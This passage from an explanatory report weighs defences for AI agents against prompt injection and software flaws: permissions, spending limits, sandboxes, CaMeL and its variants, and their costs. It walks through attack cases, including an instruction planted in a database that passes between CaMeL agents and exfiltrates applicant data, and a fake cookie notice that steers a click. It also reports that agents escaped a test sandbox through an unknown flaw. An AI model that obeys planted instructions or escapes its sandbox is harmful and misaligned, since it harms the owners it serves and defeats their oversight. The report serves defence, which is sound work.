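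Another stopgap is to warn the model about a flawed tool. An agent's model decides how to use each tool based partly on a short written description. Shi and colleagues built a system that adds security advice to these descriptions and has the model reconsider each request before sending it. Only one of 792 malicious prompts (0.13%) then succeeded. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions they collected contained any security guidance. The warning works only if the model follows it, so it is better suited to the weeks before a fix than to replacing the fix.

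### Permissions, spending limits and delays

An owner can start by removing permissions that the invoice agent doesn't need, such as permission to delete the archive or email the customer list. The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow them.

Narrow permissions also block some legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested them on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. A simulated person approved some actions that the limits would otherwise have blocked, faster and with fewer mistakes than a real person would, but the agent's success rate still fell by 8.6 percentage points.

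A spending limit caps the loss directly. Suppose the bank lets the agent pay out at most $500 a day, and the owner needs 28 hours to contain an attack, as the Dutch institute did. An attack that starts late on Monday evening would run into the early hours of Wednesday, so the criminals could take $500 on each of three days, or $1,500 in total. A limit only on the size of each payment would be much weaker, because the criminals could send many small invoices.

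The length of a payment delay has to be based on how long containment actually takes the owner. The 24-hour delay left only a 2% chance of losing the money because containment took six hours on average. If containment averages 28 hours, the same formula puts the chance at e^(−24/28), or 42%. A delay of about four and a half days would bring it back to 2%. That is still practical for an invoice due in 14 days, but not for an agent that trades shares.

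### Approval and the people who give it

Human approval adds little protection when people stop reading the requests. If a person and the automatic reviewer make mistakes independently, adding the person would reduce the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11% to 9.5%, based on the rates in the Anthropic test that Hyrax reported.

Fatigue affects experts too. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recalls that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Willison is also wary of designs that make ordinary users think about security rules.

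*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes asking users for approval less often. Reading public data would need only a basic automatic check. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data, and irreversible or outward-facing actions, such as bank transfers, would need stronger approval. The proposal is untested, but it fits the finding that Claude Code users reject many more plans than individual commands.

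### Backups and undo

Besides keeping backups out of the agent's reach, the owner needs to keep several old copies. Suppose the company makes a backup every night and discovers an attack after 28 hours. The latest backup already contains the attacker's changes. The last clean one may be up to 24 hours older than the attack, so restoring it could lose up to 52 hours of work.

Keeping a history of each change avoids much of that loss, because the owner can reverse the attacker's edits and keep the others.

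### Sandboxes and their own flaws

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits a program's access to the rest of the computer. Developers use sandboxes for agents that write and run code. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products and counted the flaws published between May 2024 and May 2026 in the engines that provide the isolation.

| Engine | How it isolates the agent | Published flaws | Flaws that might allow an escape |
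|---|---|---|---|
| runc | A container, which shares the computer's own kernel | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | A program that handles most requests in place of the kernel | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | 0 | 0 |

The researchers recorded escape flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor for the first time in 2026. They found none recorded for libkrun, but they don't treat this as a sign of safety, because its developers run no public automated testing and probably few people have looked for flaws. The number of escape flaws in runc also understates the risk, since a container is exposed to flaws in the host computer's kernel. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period, though an agent in a container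 could reach only some of them.

The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but the fix did not always reach the products built on them. Arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, during which 12 newer versions came out. The self-hosted version of E2B had used the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days, and for at least 44 of those days it lacked the fix for one possible escape flaw.

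An up-to-date engine can also be badly configured. Daytona's standard installation included the latest runc fixes, but it started containers in a privileged mode that turns off several of Docker's usual protections. Customers could not restore those protections without changing Daytona's source code.

Sandboxes can have zero-days too. Lbath and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A sandbox still makes an attack harder, because the attacker must also find a way out. But it doesn't prevent harm the agent can cause with its permitted tools. The invoice agent has to be able to reach the bank, so it could pay a criminal even from inside a perfect sandbox.

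### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, aims to prevent planted text from determining the agent's actions, even if the text misleads a model. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Suppose the owner asks the invoice agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Northgate.

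1. The planning model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An ordinary piece of software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The reading model extracts the amount and account number. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees what it read.
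4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from an email. Before it makes the payment, it checks those labels against rules that the owner or developer has set.

If the email contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the reading model cannot add one. But the attacker can still change the data. The reading model may return a criminal's account number, and the program would then send a payment the owner asked for to the wrong account.

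Willison's original design had this weakness, and CaMeL adds the labels and rules to deal with it. For example, a rule could allow payments only to accounts in the company's own supplier register. The interpreter would refuse to pay the criminal's account, or ask the owner. It would do the same with a genuine supplier's new account, because a label records where an account number came from, not whether it is correct.

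The design therefore depends on good rules, which somebody has to write and keep up to date. It also treats whatever the owner types as trusted. Tallam and Miller point out that an employee could be tricked into entering a malicious request, which the planning model would follow. CaMeL doesn't check whether a summary is true, so a planted lie could still mislead the person who reads it.

### The tasks that CaMeL loses

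*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Later tests confirmed that it stops nearly all attacks but found that it completed far fewer ordinary tasks. These tests come from *SecureClaw* (2026), *Kairos* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which each compared CaMeL with a newer design.

| Test on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Ordinary tasks CaMeL completed | Comparison in the same test |
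|---|---|---|---|
| Early result cited by Tallam and Miller | Not given | 67% | Not given |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% | 61% for SecureClaw |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40% | 87% with no defence |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | Not given | 38% | About twice as many for its own system, Randori |

Developers of rival designs ran the three later tests, and they had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. The tests also used different models and task sets, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Their agreement still makes it likely that CaMeL greatly reduces an agent's performance when its rules are on.

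One cause is that CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can infer a tool's output format from its response, but CaMeL's planning model needs the format in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add full descriptions of every tool's output before CaMeL performed reasonably. A developer needs to do this only once for each set of tools.

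A harder problem is that the rules block some legitimate tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes the developers of a similar system, who found that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, paying a new supplier means sending money to an account number from an email, which the rule forbids. Randori lets a developer mark certain data as acceptable for a particular use, which allows some of these tasks but gives up some protection.

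Requests that leave the choice of action to outside text are especially difficult. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The agent cannot plan the steps without reading the list, and an attacker may have written part of it.

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how specific the user's instructions were. Against an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older model, a standard attack succeeded on 87.5% of the most open-ended tasks and on 43% to 64% of the others. Newer models would have lower rates, but the pattern suggests that giving specific instructions is a free precaution. For example, an owner can ask the agent to pay today's invoices from registered suppliers instead of asking it to deal with the inbox.

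They also tested ten defences with a language model that rewrote its attacks after seeing which ones worked. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack on the same agent let through 28% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, which restrict an agent's tools or the data it may act on, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points and kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. On open-ended tasks, they achieved this partly by withholding the tools that change anything, so an agent could resist an attack without completing its task.

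AgentDojo may make all these defences look more useful than they would be in practice. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several on tasks where the agent has to adapt as it works. The best performer, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, completed about 80% of the AgentDojo tasks under attack but only 53% of the new ones. The share of attacks that succeeded against it was 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on the new tasks.

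### Ways around the design

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

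The researchers fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with the two-channel version.

The 12.9% average comes mostly from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had little left to prevent for those models in this test. But the attacks did not adapt to the model, and an attacker who did might succeed more often, so the design's guarantee is still useful.

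Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program that covers everything the screen might show. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

An attacker can also choose which branch of an approved plan the agent follows. Suppose the plan tells the agent to close any cookie notice on the bank's website. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and lead it to a false site, even though every step was in the plan. A rule can control a tool that sends money, but it is much harder to write one for a mouse click, because the click's effect depends on what is under the pointer.

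CaMeL also checks its rules only as the program reaches each step. The invoice agent could tell a supplier that the money is on its way and then find that it is not allowed to make the payment. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program for such conflicts before running it. If the check finds one, the planning model gets a description of the problem and tries again. The check includes paths the program would never take, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

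### Which measures have good evidence

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 measures proposed in response to AI systems that find flaws. One measure received a strong grade, six a moderate one and eight a weak one. A strong grade requires a measured security improvement in large-scale use, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years. A moderate grade requires some measured result on real software. For either grade, the evidence cannot come only from a company that sells the measure.

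| Measure | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android platform flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Less code for attackers to reach | Moderate | Removing unneeded parts of the Linux kernel cut its exposed code by 50% to 85% |
| Compartmentalisation, which separates the parts of a program | Moderate | After Chrome isolated websites from one another, reports of one type of flaw fell from nine to two in six months |
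| Automatic updates | Moderate | Silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 for manual ones |
| Least privilege, meaning only the permissions a job needs | Weak | Practitioners' advice, with no measured result |
| Isolating systems that cannot be updated | Weak | Government advice, with no measured result |

A weak grade means that nobody has measured a protection's benefit well, not that the protection fails. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the database if it had not found a key to the whole Railway account. Tests such as *Bounded Agents* have begun to measure the benefit of narrow permissions for agents, but that test used a simulated office rather than software in real use, so the grade would probably stay the same.

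Memory-safe languages, the best-supported measure, would also do little for many agents. They prevent a program from reading or writing the wrong part of memory, but the missing check in the invoice agent is a logic error, which a programmer can make in any language. Reducing the exposed code and separating the agent's parts would help more, for example by keeping the program that reads email apart from the one that holds the bank key.

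None of the evidence behind the 15 grades comes from tests against AI-based attackers. Measures that remove an attacker's opportunities should hold up better than those that depend on the attacker being slow or giving up.

### The case for relying on patches

An installed patch causes its users little trouble, while a restriction interferes with the agent's work every day. An owner who adds a sandbox, a filter and a monitor has three more programs to patch. Protective measures also fail in practice. Bankrbot's developers removed the safeguard that would have stopped the theft from Grok's wallet, and two of the five sandbox products had gone more than a year without an engine update.

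Repair may also get faster. AI can already write many patches, and Lbath and colleagues found that three software suppliers shipped many times more fixes after using AI to scan their own code. If developers can find and fix most flaws before attackers do, owners will have less reason to accept a less useful agent.

A rough calculation shows when this argument holds. Suppose the agent handles 100 invoices a month, and an employee who earns $40 an hour needs five minutes for each one the agent can't finish. If narrow permissions reduced the share of invoices the agent finishes by 8.6 percentage points, the loss reported in *Bounded Agents*, they would cost about $344 a year in employee time. CaMeL would cost about $1,900 a year if it performed as it did in *Kairos*, although invoices may be easier or harder than the tasks in that test.

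The hosted agent that installs fixes within six hours had an expected loss of $2.40 per flaw, or $240 a year for 100 flaws, so restrictions would not be worth their cost for those flaws alone. For the self-hosted agent that takes 21 days, the expected loss from the same 100 flaws is about $4,000, and narrow permissions recover their cost if they prevent a tenth of that loss.

Prompt injection changes the result for the hosted agent because no patch fully removes it. The agent's expected loss from prompt injection was about $1,900 a year, so narrow permissions would pay for themselves by preventing less than a fifth of that. CaMeL would have to prevent all of it just to break even. For an agent that controls $1 million instead of $10,000, CaMeL would be a much better choice.

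AI may also make these protections more practical. With its rules switched off, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested on industrial maintenance tasks, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Lbath and colleagues also cite a company that used a language model on OpenSSH, a widely used remote-access program, to remove a fifth of the code that strangers can reach before logging in, so any flaws in the removed code no longer need a patch.
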